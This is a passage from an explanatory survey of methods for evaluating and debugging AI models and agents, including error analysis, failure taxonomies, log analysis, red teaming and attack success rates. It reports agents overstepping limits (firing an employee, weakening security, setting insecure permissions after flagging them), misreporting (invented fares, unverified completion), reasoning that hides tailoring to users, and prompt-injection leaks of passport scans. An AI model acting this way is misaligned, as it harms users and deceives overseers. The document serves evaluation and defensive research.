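where CFR is the share of answers that match the user's view and VCR is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision. If half the answers match, and the model states the decision in 80% of those cases for user messages but 30% for tool results, then silent tailoring rises from 10% to 35%.

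In the experiment, between 43% and 58% of answers matched, depending on the condition. Each question had two sides, so some matches may be coincidences, in which case the model had no decision to write down. This casts more doubt on the absolute rates than on the comparison between user and tool, which used identical text. The researchers also wrote the tool call themselves and let the model continue, so the result may differ when an agent chooses what to look up.

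### Looking inside

Another option is to examine the model's internal numbers instead of its text. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers, called probes, on those numbers to predict whether the model uses a hint. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning did as well as a monitor, a language model that read the full reasoning afterwards. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than the monitor. So the model's internals contained information about the hint that the monitor didn't get from the text.

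A probe shows that information is present in a model, but not how the model uses it. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain that use by reverse-engineering the computations that produce an output. Chaduvula and colleagues trace the field to work on "circuits" by Olah and colleagues in 2020, and to later studies of how GPT-2 performs particular tasks. The field developed mostly separately from the responsible AI toolkits. ICX360 excludes it by design, because the toolkit explains outputs in terms of inputs.

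Wexler, who built Google's What-If Tool, also co-authored TCAV, a 2018 method that looks inside a model to measure how much a user-chosen concept affects its predictions. Chaduvula and colleagues class TCAV as concept-based and separate from mechanistic interpretability, so the shared author shows some contact between the fields but doesn't show that one grew out of the other.

### Rerunning from each step

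The effect of a written step can also be measured without opening the model. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut a model's reasoning off just before a step and let the model finish 50 times. They then did the same from just after the step. The step's importance is

$$A = Q - V$$

where $V$ is the share of attempts from before the step that reach the model's original answer, and $Q$ is the share from after it. This restores a single number, as a scalarizer does, although Du and colleagues take the measure from reinforcement learning and not from SHAP.

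In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, and later that it might have made one in the coordinates of a point. The two sentences look equally important, but rechecking the setup changed nothing, while rechecking the coordinates revealed a wrong sign and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

Language model judges that read the reasoning picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline, but scored well below the maximum that the noise in the measurements would allow. Training a judge for the task helped a lot when the reasoning led to a wrong answer, but much less when the answer was right. Models can also produce reasoning after the answer is largely settled. When Du and colleagues switched on the thinking mode of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, the share of responses in which the correct answer was likely from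 the start rose from 24% to 61%. The tests used mathematics problems and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for larger models or for agents.

A tester could apply the same idea to the booking agent, using the chance that the final email misstates the price as the number to explain. Making 50 attempts from each step of a 50-step run would take about 2,500 partial runs. The tester would also need an imitation of the booking site that can be reset to its exact state at every step. The scores would cover only the outcome that the tester picked. If the agent opened the user's passport scan for no reason, that step would probably score zero, because it has no effect on the price in the email.

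## Error analysis: from groups of rows to steps in a run

A developer with hundreds of failures can't explain them one at a time, and needs to know where most of them occur. Microsoft's Error Analysis shows this for tabular models by sorting mistakes into cohorts, or groups of rows. Agent developers now need to find which step of a run went wrong, and most of the methods for doing so did not come from the responsible AI toolkits.

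### A tree fitted to the mistakes

Error Analysis marks each row of a test set as right or wrong and fits a decision tree to those marks. It splits the rows on the condition that best separates wrong rows from right ones, such as "more than two recent loans", and then splits each part again. A person can read each branch as a list of conditions.

besmiranushi (2021), in *Responsible Machine Learning with Error Analysis*, a post under the username of the Microsoft researcher Besmira Nushi, defines two numbers for every cohort:

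$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{errors in the cohort}}{\text{rows in the cohort}} \qquad \text{error coverage} = \frac{\text{errors in the cohort}}{\text{all errors}}$$

Suppose a loan model makes 100 errors on 1,000 applications, and 40 of them fall in a cohort of 100 applicants with several recent loans. The cohort's error rate is 40%, against 10% overall. Its error coverage, the share of all the model's errors that fall in the cohort, is also 40%, but the two figures match only because the cohort has as many rows as the model has errors. Fixing every error in this cohort would cut the overall error rate from 10% to 6%. A cohort of 10 rows with 9 errors would have an error rate of 90% but a coverage of only 9%, so fixing all its errors would cut the overall rate only to 9.1%.

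In the post's demonstration, a small model predicts from US census data whether people earn more than $50,000. It is wrong for 23.65% of people overall, but for 96.77% of those who are married, have a capital gain above 4,401 and have more than 12 years of education. That rate could mean 30 errors among 31 people or 300 among 310, so the developer also needs the coverage. The rate is also strange for a yes-or-no task, because the opposite answers would be right for nearly everyone in the cohort. The model probably predicts that these people earn $50,000 or less when most of them earn more.

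Users can also pick one or two features and view the error rates as a heatmap. The tree saves them from guessing which features to pick, but a search through many cohorts will turn up some with high error rates by chance. If every row has a 10% chance of being an error, about 13 in every 1,000 cohorts of ten rows will have an error rate of 40% or more. A cohort of 100 rows with 40 errors is almost certainly not due to chance. For small cohorts, the developer should check the pattern on new data before trying to fix it.

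### A pipeline with three suspects

The post credits the underlying research to Nushi, Ece Kamar and Eric Horvitz, whose work started with image captions rather than tables. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied a system that captions photographs in three stages. A detector lists words for what it finds in the picture. A language model turns those words into candidate captions without access to the picture. A reranker then picks the best one. People found the final caption satisfactory for only 57.8% of 1,000 images.

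To find out which component to improve, the researchers paid online workers to correct one component's output, then put the correction back into the system and ran the remaining stages. Correcting the reranker's output produced a 27% gain, compared with 18% for the detector and 3% for the language model. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more. Unlike the rubric study of airline agents, this experiment tested cause.

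Some corrections to one component's output made the system's final caption worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the language model, which rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely, produced a caption about a person instead.

*Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018) introduced the decision trees. Its method, Pandora, groups the pictures by topic and fits trees that predict when people will be dissatisfied with a caption. Some trees use the content of the picture to show when the system fails, while others use the state of the components to show how it fails. A tree of the second kind might include the rule that the system fails 95% of the time when the detector's precision is below 0.8 and the reranker has fewer than five captions that people like.

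The research behind Error Analysis covered both when a model fails and which component is to blame. The 2021 tool fits its tree to input features, so it addresses only when a model fails. That made sense for a loan model with a single stage, but the research was closer to agent debugging than the product was, because it already included the search for a faulty step.

### Eureka: breakdowns for language models

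In 2024, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, including Nushi, applied the idea of cohorts to twelve language and image models in *EUREKA*. They state that they build on earlier work in error analysis. They reported results by subcategory and test condition instead of giving each model one score per benchmark. For example, they broke down instruction following by type of instruction, and question answering by the length of the text.

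No model came out best overall. The models all seemed equally good at finding a fact in a long text, but they all got worse at reasoning over the text as it got longer. The models are long out of date, but the result is a good example of what a single score can hide.

Error Analysis's tree search did not carry over to Eureka, because a prompt has no columns to search. Eureka's breakdowns instead used attributes that the researchers or the benchmarks' designers had chosen in advance, so a weakness that nobody had thought to label would stay hidden in the average.

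### Naming what went wrong in a run

The 2016 method needs a fixed workflow without loops. In the captioning system, the second component does the same job for every picture, so a tester can give it a column in a table. But the booking agent's step 12 might be a flight search in one run and a payment in the next, and the agent may return to the search ten steps later. A tester can still compare cohorts of tasks, such as direct flights and flights with a stopover. To count failures within runs, though, the tester needs names for the kinds of fault, and several teams have drawn up lists of them.

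In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four people with experience in software engineering and log debugging labeled errors in 148 traces of agents researching questions or fixing bugs in code. Each label records the error's location, type and severity, and the evidence for it. In one case, the agent wrote that it would now call a search agent, but its code only printed the request, and the annotators rated the impact as high. In another, the agent tried to show the structure of a code repository but printed the first 20 characters one per line, and they rated the impact as low.

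The annotators found 841 errors, or almost six per trace, in 575 of the 1,987 recorded operations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model at naming both the kind of error and its location, but it scored only 11%. That model dates from 2025, so the score is a poor guide to what current models can do. The error counts don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers gave the coding agent extra constraints to bring out more errors.

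With six errors per trace, the developer still has to work out which one mattered. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) defines the critical failure as the first one from which the agent does not recover. An earlier benchmark had attributed one run's failure to a step where an agent failed to read something on the web. But the system switched to a different agent and carried on, and the run became unrecoverable only later, when the system invented a file path. Labelling 170 failed runs this way took 62.5 hours. Agreement between annotators, measured on 30 of those runs, was close, with a mean kappa of 0.89.

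Microsoft's AgentRx software, which turns a trace into a list of broken constraints for a judge, automates this search. For example, when a shop's agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, the software generated a rule that recounted the options in the tool's reply. The judge, GPT-5, chose the exact critical step this often:

| Kind of run | Median steps | Judge alone | With AgentRx |
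|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed runs from earlier benchmarks | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The scores in the right-hand column are somewhat flattering, because each is the best of several set-ups for that kind of run. For cloud incidents, the best set-up used only a checklist of failure categories, not the broken constraints. Short runs also contribute a lot to the high score there, since a run of three steps leaves few wrong answers to choose from. On the long runs, a developer who trusted AgentRx would start at the wrong step more often than not. Even a real violation can be misleading. In one run, the software pointed to a blocked request at step 51, but the run had gone wrong when the agent falsely assumed it had downloaded a PDF.

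### MAST and the 310 traces

The best-known list of faults is MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes for systems in which several agents work together. Mert Cemri and colleagues defined the modes by analysing 150 traces by hand, according to *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026). The modes fall into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the result. A model then applied the labels at scale. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that this model scored 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77 in the original check against experts.

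In February 2026, researchers at IBM and Berkeley applied MAST to 310 traces of agents diagnosing faults in cloud software. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for three models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) also reports how often one type of agent error, incorrect verification, appeared in failed and successful traces from the same models.

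| | Gemini-3-Flash | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Mean recall on the task | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed trace | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Incorrect verification, failed traces | 66% | 83% | 94% |
| Incorrect verification, successful traces | 14% | 43% | 50% |

Sebin and colleagues conclude that the strongest of the three models makes isolated errors, which are easier to repair, while errors in the weaker ones accumulate. The fault counts are consistent with this, but they don't show that one fault caused the next.

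The 66% for Gemini-3-Flash is an error coverage in the 2021 tool's sense, the share of failures that show a given feature. But a lender knows an applicant's income before the model predicts anything, whereas a judge can spot incorrect verification only by reading the finished run. In MAST, incorrect verification also includes approving an erroneous result. An agent that confidently delivers a wrong diagnosis has almost always done that, so part of the link with failure follows from the definition. The figure doesn't predict which tasks will go wrong, but it suggests that an outside check before the agent finishes could catch many failures.

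Comparing failed runs with successful ones also helps avoid blaming failures on harmless behavior. More than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs included repeated steps, which MAST counts as a failure mode. Querying the same measurement several times is sensible when a service is recovering.

Incorrect verification appears in the IBM and Berkeley article first as a "fatal" flaw and later in a list of recoverable ones. This may be because whether the fault is fatal depends on the model. In the table, it is rare in Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs but occurs in half of GPT-OSS-120B's.

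A taxonomy built from one kind of system fits others imperfectly. *Ask Your Advisor* points out that several MAST modes can occur only if agents communicate with each other. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that other modes, such as losing the conversation history, require a shared process and don't arise when each agent keeps a private context. When Barke and colleagues ran AgentRx on 1,022 MAST traces, 7.6% received a label with no MAST equivalent. In *MAESTRO* (2026), model judges given the same inputs and definitions also disagreed about what had caused a failure.

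### Reading the log before trusting the score

These lists help a developer repair an agent. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, go further and argue that nobody can tell whether an agent's benchmark score is credible unless someone reads the logs. They describe three ways a score can mislead. It may misstate the agent's ability, for example when the agent finds the answers online or a grading bug rejects correct work. It may reflect real ability that doesn't carry over to real use. And a good score may hide harmful actions, such as charging a customer more than twice the correct amount.

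Their main case is the airline part of τ-bench, with 13 models. They measured how often an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task. Model judges searched the logs for tasks with faulty grading, and the researchers checked each result by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected actions contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

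If agents averaged 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks and 20.8% on all 50, they averaged only 1.6% on the faulty ones. They almost never passed the faulty tasks consistently, as one would expect if many were impossible to pass. But because the search started from tasks that nearly every agent failed, it was more likely to find tasks that wrongly fail agents than tasks that wrongly pass them. Cao and colleagues found that τ-bench also has some tasks that wrongly pass agents, so the corrected 40.0% may be a little high.

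Kirgis and colleagues then looked at 13 of the sound tasks, in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. The scores don't reflect this difference because a failed task counts the same whether the agent gave money away or did nothing. The researchers examined a cohort of tasks much as a lender would examine a cohort of applicants, but they had to read the logs to learn how the agents had failed.

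Kirgis and colleagues argue that error analysis would still be needed with better benchmarks because designers can't foresee every shortcut. This is convincing for agents with web access and a code interpreter. They also argue that outcomes aren't all that matters. A benchmark is supposed to predict behaviour elsewhere, so it matters whether a success would survive a small change in the set-up.

The harder objection is that model judges have to read most of the logs, and they make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues argue that recognizing one specific behaviour in a finished trace is much easier than acting well over thousands of steps. They also require testers to check the judge against human labels, preferably on traces not used to write its instructions. For rare disasters, such as a deleted database, they would tune the judge to miss as few cases as possible and have people check the few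 it flags. This works only if the judge flags few cases, and a judge tuned this way may raise many false alarms.

The case study shows that an outcome score can be badly wrong, though a single benchmark with known faults can't show how common this is. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) similarly treat log analysis as quality control in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. As an example, they ran a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges and used the logs to check that the test had worked as intended.

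### How much of this came from the toolkits

Eureka has a documented link to the error analysis of the toolkit years. The link is weaker for the diagnosis of single steps.

Microsoft's Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks, is a borderline case. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) shares an author, Kamar, with the earlier error-analysis work and displays the agents' errors in a heatmap, but its method has a different origin. The paper describes the method as automating "qualitative coding", in which social scientists read material closely and label recurring themes. GPT-4o wrote a postmortem for each log, gave it a few labels, and then merged similar labels over several rounds until the set stopped changing. The most common label was for agents that repeated an unproductive action, such as the same failed web search. The second most common was for tasks marked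 as complete without enough checking.

AgentRx resembles Error Analysis and has the same publisher, but its paper suggests that it developed separately. Barke and colleagues built their failure categories with grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers derive categories from the material, citing Glaser and Strauss. They compare their step checks to contracts in software engineering, which state what a piece of code must receive and return. They cite none of Nushi's papers, have no authors in common with the 2018 study, and use runs from Magentic-One only as data.

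Much of the other work has similar origins. The survey *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026) classifies MAST as qualitative data analysis. TRAIL relied on people who debug software, and stores its traces in OpenTelemetry, a standard format for monitoring programs. Kirgis and colleagues used thematic analysis, another qualitative method, to group their examples. They took two of their three threats from Campbell and Stanley's 1963 book on experimental design.

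Ordinary machine-learning practice is another possible source. In *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1*, Andrew Ng says that many habits from supervised learning carry over to agents, but he doesn't mention the toolkits. The main difference he sees is that agents can be wrong in more ways. A yes-or-no classifier can be wrong in two ways, but an agent that processes invoices can get the due date, amount, payer or currency wrong, or make a bad call to another program. Ng therefore advises developers to read a handful of outputs before choosing a metric, whereas with a toolkit the metric usually came first.

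### Checking a repair for new harm

Under the toolkits' rule, a developer who changes something to fix a fault then checks every cohort again, including those the change was not meant to affect. Microsoft's *Responsible AI* describes a tool for this, the Responsible AI Tracker, which compares versions of a model on the subset of data the change was meant to improve and on the other subsets.

In the loan example, suppose a fix cuts errors in the cohort of 100 from 40 to 10, and total errors from 100 to 80. The overall error rate falls from 10% to 8%, but errors among the other 900 applicants rise from 60 to 70. More than 10 of those 70 errors may be new. If 45 existed before the fix, for example, the other 25 applicants had correct decisions before it. Nushi's 2021 post warns about such new mistakes and recommends a separate Microsoft library, BackwardCompatibilityML, for limiting them.

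Balachandran and colleagues applied this check to language models, citing the earlier work on predictive models. They compared new versions of Claude, GPT and Llama with older ones and found several cases in which more than 10% of results got worse. The check is harder for generated text because identical runs can produce different results. In their study, three identical runs of Gemini 1.5 Pro differed on 26% of a sample of questions, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness. A single new failure after an update may therefore be due to chance, so a tester has to repeat the runs on both versions to find out.

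Agents add the problem that fixing one fault can cause another. Sebin and colleagues recommend software that detects repeated tool calls and stops endless loops. But over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs contained repetition, so a strict loop detector could also end runs that were about to succeed. Sebin and colleagues cite gains of up to 53% from structural changes such as stricter stopping rules, compared with about 15.6% from better prompts. Those figures come from earlier experiments on other tasks, and a developer would still need to compare failure modes before and after the change.

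IBM's counterpart for language models is AI Steerability 360, released in March 2026. Steering means making light, deliberate adjustments to a model's behaviour through its prompt, weights, internal activity or the way it picks each word. In *AI Steerability 360*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested a method that makes a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, give more weight to the instructions in its prompt. They used instructions that software can check, such as writing at least 500 words without commas. A second model scored the quality of each response.

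The researchers raised the steering strength from 5 to 30 in steps of 5. Beyond about 10 to 15, quality kept falling and the model also followed its instructions less well. A developer who measured only instruction following at a strength of 10 might have raised the strength further, expecting instruction following to keep improving, while one who tested only at 30 might have concluded that the method doesn't work.

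Miehling and colleagues link the toolkit to fairness research by citing a 2023 IBM study on how such methods interact when developers combine them. Microsoft's tracker applies one measure to many cohorts, whereas this test applies two measures to the same set of prompts. Either can miss harm that the other would catch. A tester could combine them by reporting both measures for each type of instruction, as Eureka did with its scores. Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that side effects may still appear in behaviour nobody thought to measure, and they plan to add broader tests.

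If a developer steers the booking agent to respect the €300 limit more strictly, the total number of overspent trips will probably fall. The developer should look separately at trips for which no fare under €300 exists. On those trips, the agent can obey the limit by reporting that it found nothing or by inventing a cheaper fare in its email, and both would pass as successes if the developer counted only overspent trips.

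## Average failure rates and deliberate attack

Suppose the booking agent handles 10,000 ordinary trips and forwards a passport scan to a stranger once, because a hotel's page happened to contain a sentence that looked like an instruction. Many developers would accept that 0.01% failure rate. But a thief who learns about the sentence can put it on a hundred hotel pages, and the agent may then leak a scan on most visits to them. The measured rate was accurate only for the pages people visited before the thief added the sentence to more of them.

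The fairness and error toolkits measure how often a system fails on typical cases. Security testers want to know whether an attacker can make it fail, and how much effort that takes. Testers often report both results as percentages, so they are easy to confuse.

### Testing as an attacker

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as someone who might break it. Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, the same year it began Fairlearn, but the team grew out of the company's existing security work. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team started by looking for ordinary software vulnerabilities and trying to fool conventional machine-learning models. By October 2024, the team had tested more than 100 generative AI products.

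One of their lessons is that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". A benchmark runs the same cases on many models, so the models are easy to compare, but it covers only harms someone has already defined. Red teamers start from a harm that would matter in a particular product and work backwards to ways of causing it. This takes more human effort but can reveal kinds of harm that no benchmark includes. At Microsoft, other teams run benchmarks such as DecodingTrust, which turned census rows into sentences.

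A harmful response in red teaming shows that a failure is possible, but not how likely the same prompt is to cause it again, because a model can answer differently each time. Bullwinkel and colleagues contrast this with ordinary security flaws, which testers can usually reproduce. They also borrow from security the goal of making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. An average failure rate doesn't measure that cost.

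Red teamers don't always act as attackers. In one operation, the team asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying their genders. They generated 50 images per prompt and labelled the genders by hand, counting results over typical cases much as a Fairlearn user would. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker elicits it deliberately, though most safety research assumes an attacker.

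To test on a larger scale, the team built PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, and released it in February 2024. Roman Lutz, a maintainer of Fairlearn, also works on PyRIT. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) credits Fairlearn with assessing fairness, InterpretML with explaining models and Counterfit, an older tool, with assessing security, but says that all three lack support for attacks on generative models. This is a fair description. Fairlearn takes lists of labels, predictions and groups, which cannot represent an attacker who chooses each input after seeing the last output. The paper cites the toolkits only as a contrast, so the citation is not evidence that PyRIT built on them.

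PyRIT has six parts. Datasets supply test prompts, converters change their wording or format, targets connect to the system under test, scorers rate the responses, and memory records every exchange. An orchestrator combines these parts into a test. The simplest orchestrators send a fixed list of prompts and collect the scores. In more complex ones, another language model reads each response and writes the next message, so most of the test cases are written during the test.

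In a demonstration, PyRIT got a practice chatbot to reveal its password on the first four of ten levels. This shows that those levels can be beaten, but not how often an ordinary player would beat them.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Testers increasingly quantify deliberate attacks, usually with the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a judge marks as successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when two such rates can be meaningfully compared.

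Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial as an analogy. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for two years and 40% on the standard treatment survive for three, the comparison is no evidence that the new treatment is better. They argue that studies of attacks often make this mistake, and they set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

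One published study reported that its method got a model to comply with 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for a rival method. However, the new method got 392 responses per request, while the rival got one. The study counted the new method as successful if the most promising response passed the judge. With 392 independent tries, a 1% chance per try gives about a 98% chance of at least one success.

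Let $p_i$ be the chance that one attempt at prompt $i$ succeeds. If the attempts are independent and a prompt counts as a success when any of $K$ attempts works, the expected rate over $n$ prompts is

$$A_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right]$$

In one hypothetical system, every prompt has a 1% chance of success per attempt. In another, half the prompts have a 2% chance and the other half never succeed.

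| Attempts per prompt | Every prompt at 1% | Half at 2%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 392 | 98% | 50% |

At 100 attempts, the first system's rate is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%. The second system's rate is $1-0.98^{100}$, or 87%, for the vulnerable half and 0% for the rest, which averages to 43%. Both systems have the same average failure rate per attempt, so a tester who measured only that average would miss the difference.

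Which system is safer depends on the attacker. An attacker with one specific goal is more likely to fail against the second system, because half of all goals are impossible to achieve there. But an attacker who would accept any goal, and knows which prompts are vulnerable, needs about 50 attempts on average against the second system and 100 against the first.

Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect when they reran the published experiment. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 prompts at each of many settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses started rising at much lower randomness, because more prompts had a small chance of success instead of almost none. Much of the apparent weakness at certain settings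 therefore came from counting a prompt as a success if any of its many attempts worked.

They also sent 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each and got at least one success on 83% of them. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 elaborate methods on that model. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but it is a good reason to require new methods to beat simple repetition.

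The second condition, validity, can fail even when the number of attempts is equal. Some of those 160 "harmful" requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that complying with the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. A high success rate on such a list partly measures a model's willingness to answer reasonable questions. Judge errors add to the problem. In one constructed example, a judge that is 80% accurate on two equally vulnerable systems produces success rates of 46% and 60%.

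Comparisons between topics can also mislead. If a model complies with more requests about adult content than about crime, the adult content requests may simply have been easier to comply with. A lender can compare error rates between cohorts because the test rows are a sample of real applicants, but a list of attack prompts is not a sample of any population until the tester specifies whose attempts it represents. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to state what counts as success, which goals the attackers have, and what resources and constraints they work with.

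The argument comes partly from fairness research. The new paper's coauthors include Wallach and Chouldechova, who derived the 2017 equation showing why fairness measures conflict. The paper cites Jacobs and Wallach and applies the four-level framework from concept to measurement. It also recommends reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method, which is disaggregated evaluation applied to the judge. The idea of describing attacks with a probability distribution comes from machine-learning security. The paper's criticism doesn't apply to red teaming that only looks for examples, because that doesn't require estimating a failure rate.

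### Microsoft's list of agent failures

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team published a taxonomy of the ways AI agents fail. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) places it in a line of security work that includes a 2019 list of failures in traditional AI and a 2020 catalogue of attacks, compiled with the research organization MITRE and 11 others. For the new taxonomy, the team drew on tests of Microsoft's own agents, reviews by colleagues (including the Office of Responsible AI), and interviews with outside developers.

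*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a whitepaper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, sorts 27 failure modes into four categories. Security failures damage the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, while safety failures typically harm users or society.

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| New with agents | 4, such as favouring some users when their needs compete | 6, such as a malicious agent posing as a trusted one |
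| Known from other AI systems | 7, such as amplifying a user's biases | 10, such as having more access than the user should |

The list still includes fairness, but in new forms. In one scenario, an agent manages calendars for staff around the world. Nobody has told it how to set priorities, so it favours people in the US and gives the others worse working hours. Bryan and colleagues cite Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard for this type of harm. In another scenario, an agent remembers a user's misogynistic remarks and eventually repeats such views to the user.

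The boxes mix failures that involve an attacker with failures that don't. "Excessive agency" is in the security column, but its example has no attacker. A manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent, which has full access to the personnel system, fires the employee. If a company sent only the security column to its red team and tested the other column with ordinary users, it could miss this failure, since few ordinary test requests would lead the agent to fire someone.

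The first version of Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures was largely a forecast. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven failure modes after a year of red teaming, which confirmed some predictions and refuted others. Testers exploited human approval, the step where an agent asks a person before acting, more consistently than any other weakness. In some runs, no single step clearly needed review, but the combined result did. Microsoft warns that testing the model alone won't reveal such failures. It rates their frequency in words such as "very high", but these ratings describe attempts by professional red teamers, so customers can't treat them as estimates of their own risk.

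Microsoft also sells a more automatic version of this testing. On 25 November 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced tests for agents in its AI Red Teaming Agent, a service built on PyRIT. They cover three risks:

- **Prohibited actions.** The customer confirms a list of actions that the agent must never take, or may take only with human approval. The service uses this list and the agent's tools to write adversarial requests, then checks the agent's replies and tool calls for violations.
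- **Sensitive data leakage.** The service fills imitation tools with invented private records, asks for them directly or indirectly, and searches the output for text in the format of, say, a bank account number.
- **Task adherence.** A judge gives a pass or fail for whether the agent achieved the user's goal, obeyed the rules and followed the right procedure. The cases include ordinary requests as well as adversarial ones.

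Chouldechova's conditions also matter here, because two companies with different lists of prohibited actions will get rates that estimate different things, even if they test the same agent. The leakage test counts any data in the right format as a leak, whether it is real or made up. This suits a scan that should miss as little as possible, but it overstates leakage if the agent tends to invent account numbers.

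Microsoft documents several limits of the service. The leakage and prohibited-action tests used only English and a single exchange with the agent. The mock tools could return invented data but couldn't simulate the effects of an action. Test runs represented only an "adversarial population" and not an "observational population" of ordinary users. A developer can therefore use the attack success rate to compare two versions of an agent under the same policy and attacks, but not to predict how many customers will see a failure.

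### Harm with no attacker

An agent can also cause serious harm when nobody is attacking it. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) studied computer-use agents and used the term "blind goal-directedness" for an agent's tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is safe, feasible or sensible in context. Coauthors Nushi and Lutz are a documented link between this study and the toolkits. Nushi's research led to Error Analysis.

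The researchers wrote 90 tasks, 30 for each of three situations. In the first, a harmless instruction leads to harmful content. For example, the user asks the agent to copy a text file into a comment on someone's post, and the file contains a death threat. In the second, the instruction is ambiguous. For example, the user wants to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder has two scripts, and one deletes all the files. In the third, the instruction contradicts itself or asks for the impossible, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone full access to them.

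A model judge, o4-mini, decided whether the agent set out to do the undesired thing and whether it fully carried it out. Averaged over nine models, the rates were 80.8% and 41.3%. The judge agreed with people in 93.75% of its decisions on a sample of 48 runs, all by GPT-4.1, so its accuracy on the other models is less certain. For four of the nine models, the results were as follows, with the last column calculated from the other two:

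| Model | Set out to do it | Carried it out | Carried out, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% | 20% |

Llama did the least damage, but mainly because it was bad at using a computer. Shayegani and colleagues make this point about both small models they tested. A more capable model with the same habits would do more damage.

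The 80.8% average comes from tasks that the researchers revised over many pilot runs so that they would reliably bring out the behaviour. This was in effect a search by hand for failures, so the average is not an everyday failure rate. It is better evidence for comparisons on the same tasks. For example, telling the agent to pause and reflect before each step cut the rate of blind pursuit from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4. Some agents identified the danger and went ahead anyway. In one run, o4-mini wrote that the requested file permissions were insecure, recommended safer ones, and then set the insecure ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may behave better.

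### Searching with harmless requests

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, automated the search while keeping the requests harmless. They started with 66 ordinary tasks from OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks. For each task, a language model proposed several plausible harms and slightly reworded the request to make each one more likely. An agent then carried out each reworded request on an isolated machine. If a judge found no harm, a model revised the wording and the agent tried again, for up to ten rounds. Other models checked that each request was realistic and did not ask for the harm. After a small change to the wording of a task to set up an account with limited access, the agent weakened the login security of the whole machine.

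The researchers first ran each original task five times. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they kept only the 58 tasks that caused no harm in any run. With GPT-5 revising the requests, the search found harm from 72.5% of its starting points in operating-system tasks and 60.8% in tasks that used several applications. It found at least one harm in all 14 operating-system tasks and in 36 of the 44 multi-application tasks.

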